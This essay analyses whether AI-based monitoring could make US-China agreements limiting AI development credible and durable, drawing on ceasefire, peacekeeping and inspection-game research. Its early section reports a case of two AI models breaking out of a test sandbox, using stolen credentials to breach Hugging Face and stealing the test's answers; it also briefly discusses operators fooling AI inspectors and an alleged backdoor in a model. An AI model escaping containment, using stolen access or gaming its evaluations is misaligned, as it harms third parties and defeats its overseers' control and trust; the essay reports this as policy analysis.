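# Can AI monitoring make international agreements on AI development credible and durable?

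## What a limit on AI would have to achieve, and where diplomacy stands

In an international agreement on AI development, states accept limits on how they and the companies they regulate build or use advanced AI systems. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no binding agreement of this kind. As in earlier arms control, a state that holds back would want to know that its rival is holding back too, but the rival has good reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its most valuable technology. AI might ease this problem. Software can monitor a data centre's power draw around the clock, and a language model could check logs that no government would hand to a foreign official and report only whether they match what the government declared. It is much less clear whether such monitoring could make an agreement between rivals credible and keep it credible for years as the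 technology changes.

### Why rivals might want a limit, and why neither wants to hold back alone

The case for a shared limit rests on dangers that spread beyond the country that caused them. Many people who build AI worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the design and training of their own successors. Each generation might build the next faster than people can check it, and developers might be late to discover that a system had goals they never intended. A milder case of lost control came to light in July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They then used stolen credentials to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took the answers to the test they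 were taking.

Governments also worry that a faulty AI system might issue a false warning or start a cyber operation that nobody ordered, and that a distrustful rival with little time to investigate could mistake the accident for an attack. Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, describes this worry from the Chinese side in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026).

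But governments also fear losing the AI race. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and finds a similar ambition in China's latest five-year plan. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government with this fear can refuse to slow down first even if it believes the warnings about runaway AI.

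How much monitoring could help depends on what a government wants. If it would most like both sides to hold back, and worries only about stopping while its rival carries on, good information about the rival is most of what it needs. If it would rather race ahead while the rival holds back, it will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, so monitoring has to be backed by penalties. Outsiders can't be confident which description fits Washington or Beijing. The answer could also change after signing, if one side came to see a decisive lead within reach. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason to break it.

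### What the terms mean

An agreement is credible when each side expects the other to comply now. It is durable when it survives shocks and changes in power, such as a new government or a breakthrough that hands one side an advantage. A deal can easily be one without the other. The current US-China trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both governments may expect compliance until that date but have no promise about what happens afterward. When Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in November, he said the two would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", an assurance that may be credible now but isn't durable because it depends on both leaders staying in power.

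Monitoring means collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing, and verification means judging from that information whether the party is complying. Enforcement means penalizing a party that has broken the agreement. Suppose satellite monitoring detects waste heat from a building whose owner registered it as a warehouse. Verification then requires judging whether the building holds AI chips and whether the agreement forbids them. If it holds forbidden chips, some government has to be willing to act, for example by cutting off chip exports. AI can do much of the monitoring and some of the verification. It can do little about enforcement, where the usual obstacle is a lack of political will, so an agreement can fail even if every sensor works. Some peace settlements rely on a guarantor, a third party that promises to protect or punish the parties so that the agreement holds.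 It is hard to see who could be the guarantor of an agreement between the two strongest AI powers.

The operator is the monitored party, which runs the chips, and the verifier is the party or body that checks the operator. Verification is easier when the operator first declares which chips it has and what it uses them for, because the verifier can then check that declaration for errors instead of searching a whole country.

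Chips are the natural thing to declare because advanced AI needs so many of them. Developers build a model by running huge numbers of arithmetic operations on thousands of specialised chips in data centres with heavy power and cooling equipment. This process, called training, changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Compute refers to both the arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the chips that perform it.

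The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the running time. If a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 per cent of capacity for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the run uses 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 operations, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model carries systemic risk. Thresholds appeal to people who design agreements because chips and electricity leave traces, whereas nobody can tell from outside a building how capable the model inside it is. But thresholds are crude. The same chips can do both training and inference, so counting chips alone won't distinguish a forbidden training run from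 heavy chatbot use.

"AI monitoring" covers two different tools. (Developers also use the phrase for monitoring their own AI agents, which is a separate subject.) One is a machine-learning classifier, a program that engineers train on labelled sensor readings until it can sort new ones. It works on side channels, which are physical traces of computation measurable from outside the chip, such as power draw or heat. It outputs a category or a probability, such as how likely it is that a cluster of chips is training a model. The other is an AI inspector, an AI system that examines code, logs or data for a verifier and reports only an agreed answer, such as whether any job last month exceeded the threshold.

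A classifier has access to few of the operator's secrets, so it may miss a violation that looks like ordinary work from outside. An inspector has access to a great deal, so the operator has to trust it not to leak secrets. The verifier has to trust that the operator hasn't found a way to fool the inspector. Neither government has much trust in the other's software, so each would be suspicious of an inspector the other built. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the model made by the American company Anthropic, after which the Chinese company Alibaba banned it for internal use. US officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models.

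For both tools, the detection rate and the false alarm rate matter from the start. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a monitor flags. The false alarm rate is how often it flags permitted work, and it means little unless it is stated per sample or per hour. For example, a classifier that takes a sample every minute and raises one false alarm per thousand samples would raise more than one a day at every site.

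### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, which would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

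The signers want the option of a pause, but they did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". No company can create that option by itself, because a laboratory that slowed down alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. According to the experts Nolan cites, the laboratories therefore want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It is unusual in the history of arms control for the people whose work would be checked to ask for verification. Their signatures, however, do not commit any state or their employers.

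The US government has so far settled for voluntary promises. In September, six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates that followed in early December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim for a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired by the company may well tell its board something useful, but gives Beijing very little reason to believe claims about American AI.

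On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, one of two wider initiatives that month. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed.

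UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further on 23 November, calling on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The two governments that matter most, China and the United States, had already taken different positions. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

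The remaining channel is direct talks between Washington and Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, two years after the previous one. The first session took place during trade talks in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi made a state visit to Washington within days, and each government then published its own account of the result. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange to occur "by November 2026". China's State Council used almost the same sentence, but wrote "AI" instead of "SI" and "in November 2026" instead of "by November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On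 AI* (2026) shows the two texts side by side. A separate Chinese readout of the leaders' conversation, which Lonergan quotes, adds that "AI must be kept under human control".

Both governments also announced a bilateral channel for AI incidents, which Bessent has described as a direct line for alerting each other to something serious. Officials have not said publicly who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Before the September summit, Xiao had proposed a similarly modest start, with designated emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, partly because experts on frontier AI mostly work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis.

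It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. In September, Bessent said that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks, according to *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in the Hong Kong financial daily 信報財經新聞. On 10 November he told an audience in New York that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged coordination on AI safety risks but does not mention a dialogue session. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Either the exchange was postponed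 or the leaders' meeting replaced it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The Shenzhen meeting produced one claimed agreement. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. On this point, Xinhua reported only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Even if both sides understood the pledge in the same way, it would be very hard to check, because an outside sensor can't measure whether a commander gave approval. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad.

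Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, and she seems right. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that give rivals a clearer view of each other and help them communicate, in the hope of avoiding accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used them during the Cold War. The September arrangements would not restrain AI development in either country or alter the balance of power between them, and they have no mechanism for verification or enforcement. If an American or Chinese model caused a serious incident and its government breached the arrangements by staying silent, the other government would have no agreed way to find out and no agreed response.

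Such a channel could still do some good, but it works only after something has gone wrong, as Gilad Abiri points out in the Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri thinks the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a powerful system. A requirement like that would at least give each government something to check in the other's conduct, though neither has yet agreed to let the other check anything.

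## What monitors and guarantors did for ceasefires and peace settlements

Since the Second World War, governments and rebel groups far more hostile to each other than Washington and Beijing have let foreign observers count their tanks, patrol their front lines and investigate their complaints. Political scientists who have compared the agreements that lasted with those that collapsed find that outside involvement usually helps, sometimes a great deal. It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from monitoring, which is all AI could provide, and how much came from the outsiders' power to protect or punish the parties.

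### Which agreements lasted

In *Scraps of Paper?*, the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna (2003) studied wars between states to test whether the text of a ceasefire makes a difference. A sceptic could argue that it doesn't, because enemies sign detailed agreements when they already mean to keep the peace and vague ones when they don't. Fortna used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk of fighting resuming at a given moment if peace has lasted until then. This let her include ceasefires that were still holding when the data ended, without guessing when they might fail.

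Fortna found that stronger agreements went with longer peace, even after controlling for how decisively each war had ended, how destructive it had been, how strong the two sides were and other conditions that affect the odds of peace. The provisions that mattered included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from outsiders, peacekeepers, and joint commissions in which the parties could take up disputes. Most of these provisions produce information, but none is purely a form of monitoring. For instance, a demilitarised zone makes troop movements easier to see but also separates the two armies.

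Barbara Walter's research on civil wars gives outsiders a much larger role. *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (Walter 1997) examined 41 civil wars from 1940 to 1990, each with at least a thousand battle deaths a year. Only 20 per cent ended in a negotiated settlement, compared with 55 per cent of wars between states. Her explanation is that states keep their armies when they make peace, whereas a government and its rebels have to merge theirs. Once a side has disarmed, it can neither punish a broken promise nor survive an attack. Both sides foresee this, so they may keep fighting even after settling every issue that started the war. Walter thinks even a disarmament plan that was 95 per cent risk-free could look too dangerous to the people who had to carry it out.

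A guarantor can change that calculation. Walter counted a guarantee as weak if an outside leader publicly promised to intervene, moderate if the outsider also sent at least 500 soldiers, and strong if it sent at least 10,000. Of the 41 wars in the data, 17 had serious negotiations. All six of those with a guarantee of any strength ended in a settlement that lasted at least five years, as did two of the eleven without one. If guarantees made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about once in 440 times. The other 24 wars had no deal to guarantee, so including them, which lowers the success rate without a guarantee to two in 35, would overstate the effect of guarantees.

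The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit Walter's explanation quite well. The leaders in these wars had no large partisan armies to disband, so neither side had to go through a period of helplessness. Rival explanations did worse, with correlations with settlement of 0.38 for a military stalemate and 0.33 for a long war, compared with 0.84 for a guarantee. The link between a mediator's presence and a settlement was too weak to distinguish from chance, although skilled mediation is a popular explanation for successful talks.

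Six cases are still very few, and some of the successes look weaker over a longer period. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success, though historians usually date the end of the civil war there to 1990. Sudan's 1972 agreement lasted eleven years before war returned. A five-year test is reasonable for a peace settlement, but it would be short for an agreement meant to outlast several generations of AI models.

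In her later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), Walter found that 62 per cent of civil war negotiations between 1940 and 1992 produced a signed bargain, but the parties never implemented almost half of those bargains. She concludes that combatants nearly always went back to war unless a third party stepped in "to enforce or verify" the transition. Because she groups enforcement with verification, her finding doesn't show what verification would achieve without enforcement.

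### What made a guarantee believable

According to Walter, a guarantor's promise is credible only if the guarantor has its own interest in keeping the peace, enough military strength to punish whichever side breaks it, and a way to show resolve by putting something at risk, such as stationing troops where an attack would hit them. In Laos and Vietnam, outside forces left after the settlements of the 1970s, often on a date they had announced beforehand, so the parties had no reason to fear them, and fighting soon resumed.

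The strength of the guarantee also depended on what else the agreement contained. Sudan's 1972 settlement had the weakest guarantee in Walter's study, a personal promise from Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie. But the settlement gave the south its own government and tax revenue, and divided the army's southern command equally between northerners and southerners. Lebanon's 1958 settlement did little more than create a four-member cabinet, and it took 14,000 American troops to support it.

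Zimbabwe's settlement of 1979 fell in between. Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops, and the rebels gathered at assembly points, many of them close to the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, where they could escape if the government attacked. White settlers kept their British citizenship, so they could leave too. These provisions made the settlement easier to sign because they made cheating less disastrous for the victim, even though they didn't make it easier to detect.

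### Do monitors go where peace is easy?

Outsiders choose where to send monitors and troops, so simply comparing conflicts that received them with conflicts that didn't can mislead. The comparison will overstate the benefit if outsiders prefer wars that are already winding down, where peace would have come anyway, and understate it if they go where war is most likely to return.

A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that, without monitors, fighting resumes after 60 per cent of hard ceasefires and 20 per cent of easy ones, and that monitors halve both rates. Out of 50 hard ceasefires and 50 easy ones, the United Nations sends monitors to 40 of the hard ones and 10 of the easy ones. Fighting then resumes after 13 of the 50 monitored ceasefires and 14 of the 50 unmonitored ones. Anyone comparing only those totals would conclude that monitors hardly help, although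 they halved the risk for both kinds of ceasefire.

Fortna's evidence suggests that the real bias often runs in this direction. *Peace Time* (2004), her book on ceasefires between states, finds that states usually invest more in keeping the peace where it is hardest to keep, and that strong agreements still markedly reduce the risk of another war. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) examines what determines where peacekeepers go in civil wars, then controls for conditions that might affect both their deployment and the difficulty of keeping the peace. It still finds that peacekeepers made an important contribution. This method is better than a raw comparison, but it can only correct for differences that a researcher can measure, which would not include a private decision by two leaders to give up on war.

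Walter handled the problem mainly by counting only negotiations in which both sides could still fight and seemed to be bargaining in good faith, so that she did not compare serious peace talks with surrenders. The order of events also supports her account. Sudan's rebels delayed signing until Haile Selassie guaranteed their safety, and Zimbabwe's rebels signed only after Britain promised troops. But outsiders could still have offered guarantees mainly to the pairs of enemies most likely to succeed, and that is hard to rule out with six cases.

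There is also evidence that outsiders can do harm by stopping a war too early. Each side learns how strong the other is by fighting. If a third party pushes them into a ceasefire while either side still expects to win better terms, that side has a reason to start fighting again, whatever monitoring and penalties the agreement provides. Political scientists who tested this idea found that ceasefires produced by third-party pressure were significantly more likely to fail. They concluded that getting the terms right, and adjusting them later, may matter more than the rewards and penalties used to enforce them.

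### What peacekeepers add

Peacekeeping offers more evidence, though peacekeepers do much more than monitor. In a 2011 interview with Rousbeh Legatis, *Q&A: 'Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works'*, Fortna discussed her 2008 book *Does Peacekeeping Work?*, which found that peacekeeping halves the risk of a return to war. UN missions did so despite what she described as too little money, too few staff and ambiguous mandates. They increased the disadvantages of returning to war and the benefits of staying at peace, and they eased each side's fears about the other's intentions.

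*Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace* also finds, from 34 comprehensive agreements signed since the end of the Cold War, that UN peacekeepers helped peace last longer. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020) reviewed the statistical studies in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*. They were confident enough in the overall benefit to say that researchers should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and instead study which practices, mandates and types of mission work, and under what local conditions. Anyone designing an AI agreement most needs to know these details, but researchers know least about them.

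Doyle and Sambanis, in a 2000 study that Fortna summarises, tried to separate the effects of different types of peacekeeping mission in civil wars since the Second World War. They judged success two years after the fighting ended. Missions that also rebuilt institutions, reformed the economy and oversaw elections clearly improved the odds of success. The evidence for observer missions, the closest equivalent to monitoring alone, was weaker, and traditional peacekeeping had no detectable effect. Each category contains few missions, so I would not read too much into the exact ranking, but the results give little support to the idea that observation is enough.

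A successful peacekeeping mission can also make a final settlement seem less urgent. Greig and Diehl (2005), in *The Peacekeeping–Peacemaking Dilemma*, found that peacekeeping discouraged diplomacy and made a settlement less likely, though the evidence was clearer for wars between states than for civil wars. An AI agreement might have the same problem if both governments became too comfortable with a temporary pause to feel pressed to negotiate what came next.

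### How information can keep a ceasefire alive

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna describes how an agreement can keep the peace by changing the parties' incentives, reducing their uncertainty about each other's intentions, and managing accidents. Monitors can help with all three.

Monitors can attribute violations. If a shell lands in a village and each army blames the other, nobody knows whom to punish, and a side that wants to restart the war can stage an attack and blame the other. A monitor who can trace the shell to a firing position makes penalties possible, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will impose them.

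Monitors can also help distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. A nervous soldier may shoot without orders, or a local commander may ignore them. If the other side thinks the enemy's leadership ordered the attack, it may retaliate and end a ceasefire that both leaderships wanted to keep. A sensor can record the shot, but intent usually has to be inferred from other evidence, such as whether the fire stopped after a phone call, whether similar incidents happened elsewhere at the same time, and whether the commander was disciplined. Joint commissions help by giving the accused side a place to explain itself before the other side reacts.

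Finally, monitors can give early warning. An army that plans a major attack has to bring up fuel, ammunition and troops. If observers notice in time, the other side can prepare, and the attacker loses some of the advantage of surprise. This warning makes it safer for each side to keep its forces away from the front.

### Sinai: monitors with a committed guarantor

Egypt and Israel had tried monitoring before they made peace. Under a 1975 agreement, American civilians operated watch stations and ground sensors near the Giddi and Mitla passes, which an army would need in order to cross western Sinai, and reported what they detected to both governments. The peace treaty of March 1979 divided the area into four zones. Egypt could keep one mechanised infantry division with up to 230 tanks in the zone nearest the Suez Canal, lightly armed border units farther east, and only police in the zone along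 the Israeli border. Israel accepted a narrow zone on its side of the border, where it could station a few infantry battalions but no tanks.

These limits are easy to verify because tanks are large and countable, the desert offers little cover, and a prohibited division would take time to arrive. The treaty provided for a UN force to check them, but the Soviet Union opposed one in the Security Council. The United States, Egypt and Israel therefore created their own organisation, the Multinational Force and Observers, which started work in April 1982 as Israel completed its withdrawal. Its observers check the zones at least twice a month, and within 48 hours of a request from either government.

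The United States was a guarantor as well as a source of inspectors. It promised Israel in a separate memorandum to respond to violations of the treaty, put its own soldiers in the force, and gave both countries large amounts of military aid that it could later cut off. It therefore met all three of Walter's conditions.

The parties also found a way to change the limits. When armed militants spread through northern Sinai after 2011, Israel let Egypt bring in troops and heavy weapons that the original treaty excluded. Without that flexibility, Egypt would have had to choose between fighting the militants and complying with the treaty. Israeli officials complained in 2025 about the scale of Egypt's deployments, but the treaty has held for more than 47 years.

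The observers weren't the only reason the peace in Sinai lasted. Egypt had recovered its territory, and Israel no longer had to plan for war with its strongest Arab neighbour, so neither had much to gain from fighting again. Sinai is good evidence that monitoring can help two governments keep an agreement they still want, but it is less informative about what happens when one of them changes its mind.

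### Eastern Ukraine: a detailed count with no penalty

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which has 57 member states, sent unarmed civilian monitors to Ukraine in March 2014. After the Minsk agreements of September 2014 and February 2015, the monitors also checked whether the parties were observing the ceasefire and withdrawing heavy weapons. They published reports almost every day. In 2017 they recorded more than 400,000 ceasefire violations, most of them explosions or bursts of gunfire.

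The reports gave the time and place of an incident and often the direction of fire. But the mission's job was to establish facts, and it generally did not assign blame. Russian-backed armed groups also restricted its patrols in the areas they controlled. A joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers was meant to help settle incidents locally, but Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017.

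Individual violations brought no specific penalty. The European Union linked its economic sanctions on Russia to full implementation of the Minsk agreements, but did not adjust them as violence rose or fell from week to week. Another thousand explosions therefore brought almost no further consequences for the side responsible. Russia armed and directed the separatists while presenting itself as a mediator. It also belonged to the OSCE, which makes decisions by consensus, so it could veto monitoring even though it was one of the states that most needed to be monitored.

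In July 2020, the parties agreed on further measures, including a ban on sniper fire and disciplinary action against soldiers who broke the ceasefire. Recorded violations then fell steeply for several months. The same mission monitored the ceasefire before and after the change, with much the same equipment, so orders to the troops probably explain more of the drop than better monitoring does.

In the days before Russia's full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, the monitors recorded a sharp increase in shelling. This was accurate early warning, but the monitors had no means of stopping the attack. At the end of March, Russia blocked an extension of the mandate and the mission ended.

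### Lebanon: one party enforces the agreement itself

Israel and Lebanon agreed to a ceasefire on 27 November 2024, after more than a year of fighting between Israel and the armed group Hezbollah. Israel was to withdraw from southern Lebanon within 60 days. Hezbollah's fighters and weapons were to leave the area south of the Litani River, and the Lebanese army was to take their place. A committee known as "the mechanism" would receive complaints and follow them up. The United States chaired it, and France, Israel, Lebanon and UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon, also took part.

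The procedure linked monitoring directly to action. Israel could report a suspected weapons store to the committee, which would ask the Lebanese army to inspect and clear it. But Israel also insisted on its freedom to strike when it thought the army had moved too slowly or when it saw a threat. It struck almost daily and kept troops at five positions in southern Lebanon after the extended withdrawal deadline of 18 February 2025. Lebanon had no comparable way to punish Israel for violations. By the first anniversary of the ceasefire, UNIFIL had recorded more than 10,000 Israeli air and ground violations.

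This was plenty of enforcement, but all of it was against one side. Israel made the accusations, judged them and carried out the punishment, and the chair was its closest ally. Hezbollah, which was not a signatory, could say that disarming would leave it exposed to an enemy that kept attacking. Israel could say that Hezbollah's efforts to rearm justified the attacks, and more evidence about either claim would not have removed the other.

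In December 2025, Israel and Lebanon tried to strengthen the committee by adding civilian representatives to what had been a military body. In January 2026, the Lebanese army announced that it had completed the first phase of its disarmament plan, south of the Litani. Open war still returned in March, after Hezbollah fired on Israel in support of Iran, and a new American-brokered truce interrupted it in April. The committee could not have resolved what triggered the war by inspecting Lebanese villages. UNIFIL is also leaving, as the Security Council decided in August 2025 to end its mandate on 31 December 2026.

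The amount of information monitors published doesn't explain which of these three agreements lasted. The OSCE published far more than the observers in Sinai, but the Sinai agreement lasted. Both governments there preferred the agreement to another war, and an outsider with influence over both was prepared to make sure they continued to.

### What cameras, drones and satellites changed

Technology has mostly let monitors observe at times and in places too dangerous for patrols. The OSCE's patrols in Ukraine usually stayed in at night, when much of the shooting happened, so the mission installed cameras along the front line. It also flew long-range drones over areas that armed groups kept closed to its vehicles, and bought satellite images to look for heavy weapons. The parties soon jammed the drones and shot some down, and after repeated losses the mission suspended its long-range flights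 from 2016 to 2018. Interference with a sensor is informative in itself, but it can be hard to tell who did it.

More recent ceasefires have relied on similar equipment. After the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025, the United States set up a coordination centre in southern Israel and flew surveillance drones over Gaza, so it did not have to rely wholly on Israeli reports. Israel and Hamas still accused each other of violations, and Israeli strikes continued.

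The conflict between Thailand and Cambodia shows a limit of satellite monitoring. After a landmine injured Thai soldiers near the border in November 2025, Thailand suspended a peace accord it had signed two weeks earlier. Thailand said Cambodia had laid new mines, which Cambodia denied. A satellite can show a truck or a trench but is unlikely to show when somebody buried a mine. Heavy fighting resumed in December and stopped with another truce at the end of the month.

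In the spring of 2025, Russia and Ukraine tried a 30-day halt to attacks on energy facilities without an agreed monitor. Each accused the other of breaking it, and no neutral body was responsible for checking the claims. In Paris in January 2026, Ukraine's supporters included an American-led mechanism for monitoring and verification in their plans for a wider ceasefire.

AI could help monitors analyse large volumes of material. Software can search hours of video for muzzle flashes, or compare satellite images and mark where vehicles have appeared, so that people need to check only the likely cases. This would have helped an organisation that had to count hundreds of thousands of explosions. But it's hard to find a public test from a recent ceasefire that gives the software's detection rate or false alarm rate, or a case in which its output settled a dispute between the parties. The missions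 that struggled in 2025 and 2026 mostly had problems other than the volume of material.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

The largest difference between ceasefires and AI agreements is that people can usually see or hear a ceasefire violation. Both armies in Ukraine knew when they were under fire, and the monitors mainly confirmed it for everyone else. A government would have much more trouble noticing a forbidden training run in a foreign data centre, so a good monitor could tell it something it didn't know. I therefore think the Ukrainian experience is less discouraging for AI monitoring than it looks. If fear of hidden cheating keeps two governments from reaching an agreement, detection might help them more than it helped the armies in Ukraine. The ceasefire studies can't confirm this, because most of the violations they examined were not hidden.

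The lesson about accidents applies better to AI agreements. An AI company could exceed a compute limit without its government's knowledge, much as a local commander can open fire without orders. The other government would then need to know whether a careless company or a national programme was responsible, and it couldn't learn this from classifiers that read power draw. A joint commission with named members and a procedure for explanations could help.

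Egypt and Israel's agreement survived a change in circumstances because they could revise its troop limits in Sinai by consent. AI limits would surely need revision much more often, so an AI agreement should also allow it. The OSCE mission in Ukraine depended on periodic approval from a state it was supposed to watch. An AI agreement could avoid that weakness by letting monitoring continue unless both governments agree to end it. Either government could still switch off the sensors or expel the inspectors, but only by openly breaking the agreement.

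The guarantor is the hardest part to reproduce. Britain was more powerful than both sides in Zimbabwe, and the United States could reward or punish both Egypt and Israel. No country has that kind of power over the United States and China, and each can veto action by the UN Security Council. They would have to enforce an agreement against each other, using the tools Walter describes in relations between states, such as reciprocal punishment, economic pressure and withholding key resources.

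Two states that agreed to limit AI training would start from a safer position than the parties to a civil war. Each would keep its army, its engineers and its chip industry. Walter observes that states often cooperate despite the risk of cheating if they can limit the damage it would do. For AI, that damage would depend on how large a lead a cheater could build before the other side found out and caught up.

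## Working out how much detection deters cheating

Designers of an AI agreement can partly calculate how much damage a cheater could do before its rival noticed and caught up, and how much monitoring would make cheating not worth the risk. Game theorists have worked on such problems since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of how to inspect for weapons. Their results apply to AI with little change, although the numbers a designer would have to put into them are much less certain.

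### The deterrence threshold

Suppose a state would gain G from a successful violation and lose L from a caught one, both measured against compliance, which counts as zero. "Caught" here means caught early enough for the other side to respond before the violation pays off. If the chance of that is p, a state that cheats can expect (1 − p)G − pL on average. Compliance is the better choice when this is negative, which happens when

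p > G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 15, the threshold is 10/25, or 40 per cent. Cheating brings an average gain of 2.5 at a 30 per cent chance of detection and an average loss of 2.5 at 50 per cent. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for arms control treaties in general.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends only on the ratio of the gain, G, to the penalty, L. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10 per cent chance is enough, but if the gain is nine times the penalty, the chance must exceed 90 per cent. A detection rate is therefore of little use for judging deterrence without an estimate of L, which depends on what the other parties would do after an alarm. Technical proposals often don't specify this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers detection but does not specify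 what response would deter a violation.

G is just as hard to estimate, because it depends on what a rival government privately believes about AI. If L is 15 and the designer knows only that G is between 5 and 20, the threshold could be from 25 to 57 per cent. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) discusses this problem and describes one approach that maximises "excess deterrence", which in effect leaves a margin for misjudging the other side. An AI agreement would need a wide margin, because G is very high for a leader who sees AI as a race to be won.

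The probability of detection, p, should be the one for the cheater's best route. If a verifier has a 70 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run in a declared data centre and a 20 per cent chance of finding a secret data centre, a rational cheater would build the secret one, so the regime's detection rate is roughly 20 per cent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) makes this argument, with the caveat that it ignores differences in cost between routes and the possibility that a cheater spreads a violation across several routes.

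### Slow cheating and fast cheating

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation to the point where it yields a lasting advantage. Suppose a monitor has a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation each month. The chance that it misses for twelve months in a row is 0.9^12, or 28 per cent, so it catches 72 per cent of twelve-month breakouts. Over three months, it catches only 27 per cent. With G = 10 and L = 15, the same monitor deters the slow violation but not the fast one:

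| Breakout time | Chance of detection in time | Average payoff from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 72% | −7.9 |
| 6 months | 47% | −1.7 |
| 3 months | 27% | +3.2 |
| 1 month | 10% | +7.5 |

The break-even point is just under five months. The monitor would need a monthly detection rate of about 16 per cent to deter a three-month breakout, and 40 per cent to deter a one-month breakout. Any time the other side takes to confirm an alarm and act on it also shortens the window for detection. If that takes two months, a three-month breakout leaves one month for detection, and the chance of catching it in time drops from 27 to 10 per cent.

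The 72 per cent figure holds only if the chance of detection each month is independent of what happened in earlier months. It is often too high, because an operator who has found a way to hide a training run in January can probably still hide it in June. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the operator's method defeats the monitor completely, and that otherwise the monitor has a 20 per cent chance of catching the violation each month. The chance of detection in the first month is still 10 per cent, but the chance over twelve months falls to 47 per cent. Adding a different kind of sensor might reveal a violation that the first sensor cannot detect, which running the first sensor for longer is unlikely to do.

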